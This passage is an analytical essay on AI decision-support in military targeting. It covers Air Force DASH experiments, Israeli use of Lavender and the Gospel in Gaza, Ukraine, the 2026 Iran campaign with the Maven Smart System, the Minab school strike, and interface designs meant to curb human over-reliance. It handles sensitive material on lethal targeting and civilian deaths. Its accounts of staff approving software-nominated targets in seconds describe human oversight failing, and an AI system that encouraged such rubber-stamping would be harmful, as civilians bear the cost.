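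This is a fair objection, and the answer depends on whether faster software brings attacks forward or adds new ones. There is some reason to expect that it adds them. Lyngaas reports that retired General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, said the pace of operations in Afghanistan had been limited partly by how fast staff could find targets. Data analytics and later AI loosened that limit. The military could then carry out far more strikes, but it also needed more people to review and approve the targets.

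### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has compared people with software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The team that develops its Advanced Battle Management System led the 2025 experiments, and a training squadron hosted them in Las Vegas. Six companies and one military team built the tools for each of the second and third experiments. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing was a partner in both, and it also collected data on the operators in the second experiment.

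| Experiment | Task | People | Software | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Working out which actions are possible and permissible against something detected | Baseline | About seven times as fast | No more than people made, according to the Air Force |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Officially similar to people's, but some options were not viable |
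| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drawing up courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48 percent of people's options were viable, against 97 percent for the best tool |

The second experiment produced the largest speed-up. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the software at roughly 400 times the staff's speed per option. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, warned that not all of its options would work. For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. A tired officer could easily miss an error like this because the plan looks sensible.

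The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* was more positive, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true if the staff also made many mistakes. According to the same release, one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

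The eight seconds cover only generating the options. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten, she will spend 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three options from scratch. She could check only the most promising one, but then the other nine are of little use to her. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can review that many, so in practice software would also have to choose which ones a person sees.

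The third experiment is the best evidence that software can be more accurate as well as faster. Henley gives the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained their limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The operators also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and networks. The company with the 97 percent score had tidied the data and rewritten the briefing material so that its software could read it, which might not be possible during a battle. Ohlund thought none of the tools was ready for operational use.

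The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, which favours the software. A plan can be "viable and tactically valid" and still be unlawful. Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces among the factors the tools considered. "Risk" might include risk to civilians, but Henley reports no measure of civilian harm. The organisation developing the system also ran the experiments. The results give good reason to think software can help staff produce workable plans under pressure, but little evidence about how well anyone verified a target or weighed expected deaths.

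### Where the saved time goes

Gathering information faster is different from deciding faster. If staff spend 40 minutes collecting information on a target and 20 minutes weighing it, software that cuts collection to five minutes saves 35 minutes per target. The staff could use that time to weigh each target for 55 minutes. They could also keep weighing each one for 20 minutes and handle 2.4 times as many targets, or stop weighing them and handle 12 times as many. The same software allows all three, and the force chooses among them.

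An American brigade chose to use some of the time it saved with AI for thinking. In an April 2026 exercise in Louisiana, the 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division used language models to analyse its mission, draft orders and process more than 25,000 reports in ten days. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the brigade could send out a first warning order in under half an hour, which left more time for war-gaming. Its battalions finished their defences 72 hours early and used the time to rehearse. The brigade did not let the models devise courses of action, because Bell thought they did not understand three-dimensional space.

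This is one commander's account of an exercise, but it is a good example of what the human-centred approach recommends. It also partly addresses Stewart and Hinds's doubt that speeding up the earlier steps leaves more time for judgement at the end. They argue that people need time throughout the process because they come to understand a situation by working through it. The brigade avoided this problem by automating much of the paperwork and keeping the main planning with its staff, but a force that automated the planning too would not.

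Elsewhere, the saved time has gone into doing more work. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment that linked several tools. One participant, Captain Adam Sochia, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. This is only an impression, because the Air Force was still analysing the data, but the extra output was what impressed him. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a later DASH experiment, a researcher says that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Whether this improves judgement depends on how much more work the operator then receives.

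Ohlund expects people's role to change. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says that with a human "on the loop", the computer would make and rank all the recommendations, and the person would "just make some final decisions". That person would still be "in the loop" as the term is usually used, but would do much less of the thinking.

Speed can also directly help people comply with the law. If families enter a building ten minutes before a strike, a crew that finds out quickly is more likely to abort in time. A force that wants to protect civilians should be slow to approve most attacks but quick to cancel them, and it could use the same fast sensors and networks for both.

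### Does the law require a force to slow down?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions but sets no minimum time for checking a target. If waiting an hour would allow a better check and has no disadvantage, waiting is feasible and the force should wait. Military doctrine also supports waiting. According to one planning manual quoted by Stewart and Hinds, when time is available and acting sooner brings no advantage, "there can be little excuse for not taking the time to plan adequately".

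At the other extreme, a delay that would leave a platoon under fire may well not be feasible. The difficult cases are those in which waiting would only slow the force down. Speed can matter militarily, for instance if the enemy will disperse his aircraft by morning. But if a general wish to move fast were enough to rule out a delay, the duty to take precautions would shrink as software got faster, until it required almost nothing. The rule is probably better read as requiring a commander to be able to explain what the force would lose by delaying this particular attack. Courts have not settled the question, and armed forces may well read the rule more loosely.

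A force can also create its own time pressure. If it had more trained people available but assigned five reviewers to work that needed 20, it can hardly claim that longer checks were impossible. Whoever set the staffing and the number of nominations could have prevented this pressure, which the reviewers cannot fix themselves.

The time available for judgement varies greatly between a planned strike, a fleeting target and an incoming missile. A planned strike on a building that has been in use for weeks leaves time to watch it, compare sources and consult a lawyer. Some planned strikes are urgent, such as those on the first night of a campaign, when surprise matters, but the force can do most of the checking for these in advance. Often the urgency comes only from the schedule, which the force can change.

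Decisions are harder when the target may soon escape. The War on the Rocks essay describes an enemy commander, responsible for many deaths, who is preparing to leave the compound where intelligence has located him. A strike would be lawful, but he is also involved in secret ceasefire talks, and the compound is next to an important cultural site. Under British doctrine, the legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser addresses whether it should. Both questions still matter when there are only a few minutes to decide, but they are harder to answer.

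Time pressure reduces the number of feasible checks, but the presumption of civilian status still holds. If an officer still doubts whether a man is a fighter when he reaches his car, she must let him go. The military disadvantage can be serious, because he may be who the analysts think he is.

People have to make most of the judgements about an incoming missile before it appears. According to the essay, automated air defences operate within narrow conditions that people set in advance. An officer can decide what speeds and flight paths count as a threat, when the battery may fire automatically and which air routes to keep clear. Once the missile appears, she may have time only to stop an obvious mistake. The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 show that this arrangement can fail if the preset conditions do not suit the place, so someone has to revise them as the situation changes.

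Automatic decisions are justified in missile defence because waiting is likely to get people killed and adding staff would not provide more time. A correctly identified missile also has no civilians inside it, although its debris can fall on people below. These conditions rarely apply to an attack on a block of flats, so the need for automatic air defence is a poor argument for approving strikes on buildings in seconds.

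### Tactical patience and the faster enemy

The ICRC's main recommendation on speed is "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing a decision to allow time for thought. Armed forces practised this long before AI. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC asked them to consider how to maintain it when they use decision-support software, for example by slowing down at certain points in planning. It leaves forces to choose those points and does not ask for a pause before every attack. One sensible point would be before staff accept a list of nominations, when changing course is still easy. The ICRC also worries that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, which would endanger soldiers as well as civilians.

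Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls more firmly for speed and scale to stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". This would limit how many decisions users make per shift as well as how quickly they must make each one. A force would have to test to find the limit, because overloaded officers may not notice that they are overloaded.

A force that takes time to exercise judgement could lose to a faster enemy, particularly one that cares less about civilians. The War on the Rocks essay accepts that Western forces have to match their adversaries' capabilities, and that current review procedures are too slow for operations at machine speed. It argues that restraint strengthens a force by holding alliances together and maintaining public support for a war. That is plausible over several years, but it will not persuade a commander who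 expects to lose her brigade within hours.

A commander might be more interested in where the speed comes from. Two of the four steps in Boyd's loop, observing and orienting, are about understanding the situation, and completing the loop quickly is of little use if she misjudges the target and bombs a taxi office. Bell's brigade saved days by drafting orders faster and left the main planning decisions to people. A force can also add reviewers to handle more targets without spending less time on each. Reviewers are expensive and take years to train, but many of the weapons they would be approving are also expensive and take years to produce.

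These replies do not fully answer the objection, because some genuine targets will escape while officers are still checking, and an enemy who does not check may sometimes strike first. The objection is strongest for missile defence and for fire against artillery that is already shelling someone, and much weaker for a list of buildings, which cannot move while officers check them.

The War on the Rocks essay also proposes speeding up the review itself with a second AI system, a "live red team" that would look for legal, ethical and strategic reasons against each recommendation. This could help a reviewer with five minutes find the clinic on the ground floor. But the essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can take up the time the machine saved, and that software may already have narrowed the options before a commander sees them. The second system would need its own data, or it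 might repeat the first one's mistakes.

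## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Israel, Ukraine, Russia and the United States have all used AI to help find or choose targets in recent wars, so evidence about speed and judgement no longer comes only from experiments and exercises. The wartime evidence is patchy because armed forces keep most of the details secret. What outsiders know about how long people had to decide and what they could check comes largely from anonymous officers and officials.

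### Gaza

After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used two AI systems to nominate targets in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *Lavender*, an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call. According to the news site Common Dreams, he spoke to six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of generating targets with AI.

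According to the officers' account excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had marked someone. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. The army allowed this despite knowing that Lavender made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* relays a figure of 37,000 people marked by the system as potential targets. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family.

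Checking that a target is male catches very few errors. If Lavender mistakes a male plumber for a militant, he still passes the check. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Both calculations assume that the officers' figures apply to every name, which the reporting doesn't establish, and it is unclear how many of the 37,000 the military attacked. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, and some of them would count as correct under a broad definition of membership.

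The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirms that its intelligence officers use AI but says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Nover notes that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

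The two accounts are partly compatible. Directives can require an independent examination that a unit under pressure completes in 20 seconds, and software that only advises can still determine the result if nobody questions the advice. Testimony from six officers with first-hand experience is fairly good evidence that some staff worked this way early in the war, but it can't show how common the practice was or how long it lasted. The military's approval logs might show both if they record times and rejections.

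Reports give less detail about how people reviewed the Gospel's output. The Conversation relays an earlier +972 report that the system generated targets "almost automatically". War on the Rocks, in an essay on Israel's counter-insurgency methods, puts the pace at 15,000 strikes in the first 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. It also describes rules of engagement that allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and argues that permissive rules, more than AI, drive much of the harm. If an order already accepts 15 civilian deaths for a junior fighter, an officer who follows it will approve the strike as readily after an hour's thought as after 20 seconds.

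The same essay makes a case for using AI in targeting. It counts about 773 civilians among the roughly 1,400 Palestinians killed in Israel's 2008–09 operation in Gaza (55 percent), and 1,462 among the 2,251 killed in 2014 (65 percent). People chose those targets, and the essay suggests that AI could reduce errors if the rules of engagement were strict and its assumptions sound. The figures show that human control of targeting doesn't guarantee restraint. But the essay gives no comparable civilian share for the war that began in 2023, so it doesn't show that AI improved anything.

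### Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Ukrainian forces received a basic version of Project Maven after Russia's invasion in 2022, to help them identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes mixed results. Snow, dense foliage and decoys interfere with the software, and its accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

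The best-known claim about Ukrainian decision times comes from a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, had invited five witnesses. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the commission heard that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. It also heard that an approval button does not show that a person is in control if she lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. The second point is very close to the fourth premise of the human-centred argument.

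The witnesses listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) come from two human rights organisations, two policy institutes and a university. None spoke for an armed force. The phrase "hours to minutes" is a description rather than a measurement, and it doesn't specify which part of the process got shorter. Software that sends a drone crew's coordinates straight to an artillery battery, instead of through three headquarters, reduces the time for human judgement only if one of those headquarters used to check the target again.

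Ukrainian forces have mostly kept a person in the loop, for practical reasons. An interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes drones that could find and attack a target alone by combining a chip for recognising targets with another for autonomous flight. Commanders don't allow this because the software makes too many mistakes and raises too many false alarms. Even an army fighting for its country's survival considers human approval worth the delay, but this reason for requiring it would disappear if the error rate fell far enough.

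Jamming can take away an operator's ability to cancel an attack. Many newer systems are designed to stay on a target when electronic interference cuts their radio link, according to AP, which interviewed the head of Ukraine's Defense Artificial Intelligence Center. Suppose an operator picks out a military truck and loses the link 15 seconds before impact. If civilians then walk up to the truck, she can neither see them nor call off the attack, although Article 57 assumes that somebody can. A jammed drone without this guidance may come down on whatever is below it, so removing the guidance isn't obviously safer.

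Russia may have gone further than using AI for decision support. The New York Times has reported that Russian forces are testing and deploying drones that identify and strike targets in Ukraine without a person making the final decision. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* repeats this and adds that one of these drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, killing three civilians. If these reports are correct, the drone was an autonomous weapon. It is not publicly known how its software classified the petrol station or what instructions the people who launched it had given.

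### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of the effort to label drone video. The platform combines more than 150 kinds of data. It also runs Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, despite a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.

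Accounts differ on what Claude does there. In March 2026, Albergotti wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scans and summarises documents. Air Force Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. Lyngaas's sources say it helped flag potential targets. These differences matter because a commander who reads a summary still has to decide what follows from it, while a legal adviser who receives a drafted justification starts from the conclusion that the strike is lawful.

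*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions against imagining one algorithm that takes in raw data and puts out an approved target. Maven puts many separate tools on one screen, and only some of them use AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom) and ran the campaign, has confirmed in a video message quoted by RTÉ that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", but he did not give a breakdown.

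The Washington Post reported strikes on 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Experts cited by RTÉ put this at about twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel together claimed to have struck 4,000 targets in four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State.

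It is harder to say how long anyone had for each target. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the US agency that runs Project Maven, said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. It also reports his earlier claim that a team of 20 using Maven outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 invasion. If those 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. But Whitworth did not claim that one team works at this rate, and his "decisions" include dismissing targets, which may take only a moment. Officials who took part in a later Pentagon inquiry said that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

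Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", and that AI was not making lethal decisions. Cooper has said much the same. No published evidence contradicts their literal claims, and a person probably did approve every American strike. But Hegseth's statement does not address how long people had to decide or what they could check.

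### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Iranian state media had earlier claimed that at least 168 children died. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist pointing out that every figure at the time came from the Iranian authorities.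 The US government has not confirmed a toll or publicly accepted responsibility.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and American intelligence still listed it as part of the compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances. By 2018 it had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. It had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

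In March 2026, unnamed former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame, not AI. The compound was a planned target, probably from a list Centcom had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, AI might have prevented the disaster, because software is good at detecting small changes between images.

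Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg a more complicated explanation in September. They agreed that the intelligence was old and that analysts had missed chances to correct it, but added that the order for an overwhelming first day had left less time to finalise targets. They also said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why staff expected this. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut most of those posts.

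If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which people took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. The company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This addition suggests that the earlier version did not do the checking that staff had assumed it did.

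No published official finding establishes that AI played a role in the Minab strike. The evidence that it did consists of anonymous descriptions of an unpublished investigation, and these concern people's trust in Maven, not a machine mistaking a school for a barracks. Even "reliance on AI" may be too specific, since Maven also displays ordinary database records. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, yet also mentions an "AI-generated target list" to which the site had been added, which is different from a list compiled by people over decades. The *Los Angeles Times* article partly connects the two, because it describes the site entering Maven with its old classification and emerging as a recommended target for the first day. It does not explain which part of Maven produced the recommendation, and no public evidence shows that Claude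 was involved.

The evidence for human error is much stronger, because anyone can examine the satellite images. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". That wording matters because the ICTY held in *Galić* that recklessness can make an attack on civilians wilful but negligence cannot. The mission, which is not a court, found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser at the Pentagon, told Lyngaas that American investigators would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

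Even the timing of the missiles is uncertain. A caption in the Fox News article mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that a munitions expert consulted by Reuters thought the images and videos suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes on the school and the compound. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, somebody might have had time to learn what the first missile had hit and stop the second.

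The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. Officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. But in October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials intended to hold it back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A draft defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but that would not necessarily make the report public.

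### Information, time and the power to refuse

The people who approved the Minab target clearly lacked information that their own government had. Lack of time is a weaker explanation, because the target was a fixed site and the changes to it had been visible for at least eight years. If rechecking one site takes half an hour (an invented figure), 13 analysts could recheck 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. The rush in late February may explain why nobody caught the mistake then, but not why nobody had corrected it earlier. Albergotti's sources say that a site identified as a school would have come off the list, so somebody had the power to refuse the target but apparently had no reason to use it. No public account describes an officer who raised doubts about the compound and met with resistance.

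In Gaza, officers reportedly lacked time to review targets, but their account suggests that their orders were at least as much of a problem. Staff who were not required to look at the raw intelligence might not have done so even with ten minutes to spare. One officer told +972 that he had no added value "apart from being a stamp of approval". That could mean that he was unable to refuse a target, or that he never knew enough to want to. Incentives can also make officers hesitate to reject targets even when they have full authority to do so. Hehir describes military interfaces that award points for hits, which units can exchange for more weapons.

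These failures are hard to tell apart from the outside because each ends with a destroyed building and a recorded approval. One can also cause another. An officer with 20 seconds to decide will not open the file, so the lack of time leaves her without information. To distinguish the failures, an investigator would need to know what was on her screen, which documents she opened and for how long, whom she could have called, and how often her colleagues rejected targets. Armed forces classify such records, if they keep them at all. The people who do talk often have something at stake. Palantir has a product to defend, and officials may prefer to blame another office or a machine.

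Some armed forces may not know whether AI helped select a particular target. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

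When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to his death, a Centcom spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of AI anywhere in the targeting process, then said that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. If Centcom cannot match the strike to Moore's list, it may have found no indication of AI only because nobody recorded its use.

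AI's role in selecting a target can go unrecorded. Computer vision might mark a vehicle on a satellite image. An analyst then confirms it, a second analyst adds it to a target file and a commander approves the file weeks later. Unless someone records that software made the first mark, the file looks the same as one compiled by hand. Investigators don't usually ask whether AI was involved, either. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they examine whether civilians came to harm, not what technology helped select the target.

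By 2025 Whitworth's agency was using AI so routinely that it had introduced a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. Such a label could show a later investigator where a nomination started, if it stays attached as the target moves through vetting, approval and attack. Whether it does is not public. According to Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March 2026 whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting.

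## Designing systems that let people meet their duties

The people who reviewed the Minab target apparently had the power to refuse it but saw no reason to. Software could have given them a reason by showing that the target's entry was years old. Good design can supply much of the information a decision-maker needs and protect some of her time, but it contributes less to her authority, which comes mostly from orders.

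### From a duty to a test

Designers can turn a legal duty into a system requirement by asking what a person must be able to see or do to fulfil it. They can then design a test of whether people can actually see or do it in the time they have.

The duty to do "everything feasible to verify" a target is too vague for an engineer to build to, but she can meet a requirement that the screen show the source and date of each item behind a target nomination. A date in small grey type at the bottom would meet that requirement, but reviewers might not read it. So she also tests the system by giving reviewers some nominations that rest on outdated records and counting how many they send back.

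| Duty | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Each item shows its source and age, and items from the same source appear as one | Include nominations that rest on old or double-counted data. How many do reviewers send back? |
| Presumption in doubt | Uncertainty and contrary evidence appear beside the supporting evidence | Include buildings with signs of civilian use. How many do reviewers reject? |
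| Proportionality | The screen shows who is probably there, the range of expected harm, and other weapons, times and targets | Keep the casualty estimate the same but lower the military advantage. Do decisions change? |
| Cancelling an attack | Whoever is watching the target can stop the attack before impact | Have civilians appear at a random moment. How often does the stop work in time? |
| Accountability | The system saves what the person saw and how long she had | Give an outsider only the record. Can she reconstruct the decision? |

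Some of these requirements need information from outside the system. In the command-post example, a building that scored 0.87 had only a 12 percent probability of being a command post, because just one in 50 of the buildings screened was one. The display could show that probability, but somebody would first have to estimate the share of command posts among the buildings, perhaps by checking a random sample. A sample of 200 would contain about four command posts, so the estimate would be rough and the display should show a range for the probability.

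A force can check whether a system meets the requirement for cancellation by adding up the delays and comparing them with the time available. Suppose a missile flies for 40 seconds and the crew can divert it until ten seconds before impact, which leaves 30 seconds to cancel. If the video arrives three seconds late, the operator needs eight seconds to recognise a family, and the abort command takes four, she can stop the strike with 15 seconds to spare. She would run out of time if she also had to call a headquarters that takes a minute to answer. These figures are invented, but a force can measure its own.

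The ICRC's 2025 recommendations to developers make many of the same points. In Recommendation 2, the ICRC asks for interfaces that let users challenge an output and see how old the underlying data are and how much weight the system gave them. It also warns against overwhelming users, which limits how much a designer can put on one screen. Recommendations 3 and 4 cover the data, which should include where civilians are and how they move, broken down by sex, age and disability where feasible. The data have to come first, because an interface cannot display people the system failed to detect.

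### Making people look before the software answers

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the usual remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the software is.

Cognitive forcing functions, which belong to the first family, interrupt a quick, automatic answer so that the person has to think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

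In targeting, a system could first show the officer the photographs and intercepts for a nominated target, with their dates but without a score or a coloured box. It would reveal its score only after she records what she thinks the building is and how sure she is. If her assessment differs from the system's, she would go back to the items that explain the difference or pass the case to a colleague.

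Requiring staff to enter their own estimate before they see the software's score takes time even when the case is easy. Staff in a hurry may enter "unclear, 50 percent" every time to get to the score. The software also still chooses which items to show, so it can lead them to its conclusion before they see the score.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs of this kind on civilians. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them, but misread a quarter of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make a choice before seeing them, which they could then revise. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

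| | All meals | Meals the AI misread |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The AI helped participants overall, but its wrong suggestions made their choices much worse, and the forcing designs reversed a little under half of that effect. Participants followed wrong suggestions 64 percent of the time when they saw them immediately and 48 percent of the time with a forcing design. On the full task, which included finding the best substitute, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The forcing designs worked about equally well, whether participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait for it or make their own choice first.

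Other civilian results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They did worst with people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. This failure deserves some weight because judging whether a patient is dangerous is closer to targeting than choosing between rice and cauliflower is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures with positive effects, but reports that several others had no effect or made things worse.

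Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice probably protects an officer from following wrong advice only if she can then check who is right. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants answered first but had nothing to consult afterwards, and answering first did not protect them. The West Point cadets also answered first, but in the easier rounds they could check the picture, and they seldom followed wrong advice in those rounds. Neither study included people who saw the advice first, so we can't tell from them how much the order itself mattered.

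### Explanations that help and explanations that don't

Explanations belong to the second family, and many designers try them first. They have worked poorly unless they make an error easy to see. *AI Watchdog* summarises five civilian studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) compared several formats. Participants' average over-reliance was zero with the most obvious format and higher with written explanations.

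Language models produce written explanations most easily, but *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. An officer given a well-written paragraph on why a building is a headquarters may therefore be worse off than one given only the score. Links to sources look more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while clickable sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

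For the school in Minab, a good explanation might have been two satellite images side by side, one from when the database entry was made and one from the week of the strike. A reviewer could have seen the new wall and football pitch in seconds. A paragraph about the compound's links to the Revolutionary Guard would have taken longer to read and hidden the problem.

### Limits, pauses and second reviewers

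A system can limit how many nominations it sends a reviewer, based on how long a proper check takes. If a reviewer has six working hours in a shift and needs 20 minutes per check, the system sends her at most 18 nominations. The others wait, and lapse when their data become too old, so the force loses some real targets. The limit fails if a commander can raise it on a busy day, or if the reviewer clears all 18 in the first hour. The argument for such a limit rests on arithmetic, and none of the experiments above tested one.

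A built-in pause keeps the approve button inactive for a set time, or until the officer has opened certain items. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists lighter versions, such as an extra click or a disclaimer. A pause slows operations, and staff may use it to open the next file. Tying the pause to a task, such as looking at that morning's image, makes it harder to use the time for other work. The designer should also exempt the cancel button and air defence against incoming missiles from the pause.

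A second reviewer helps most when her mistakes are different from the first reviewer's. Suppose ten of 100 nominations are wrong and each reviewer misses half of the errors. Both will miss the same 2.5 errors on average if their mistakes are independent, but if they trust the same misleading photograph, they may miss the same five, and the second review catches no additional errors. The second reviewer should therefore not see her colleague's answer or the software's score, and should start from a different source if there is one.

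Letting either reviewer block a nomination also increases the number of sound targets the force rejects. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, independently of the other, the pair will reject 19 percent. A force might accept that rate for blocks of flats but not for artillery shelling its troops.

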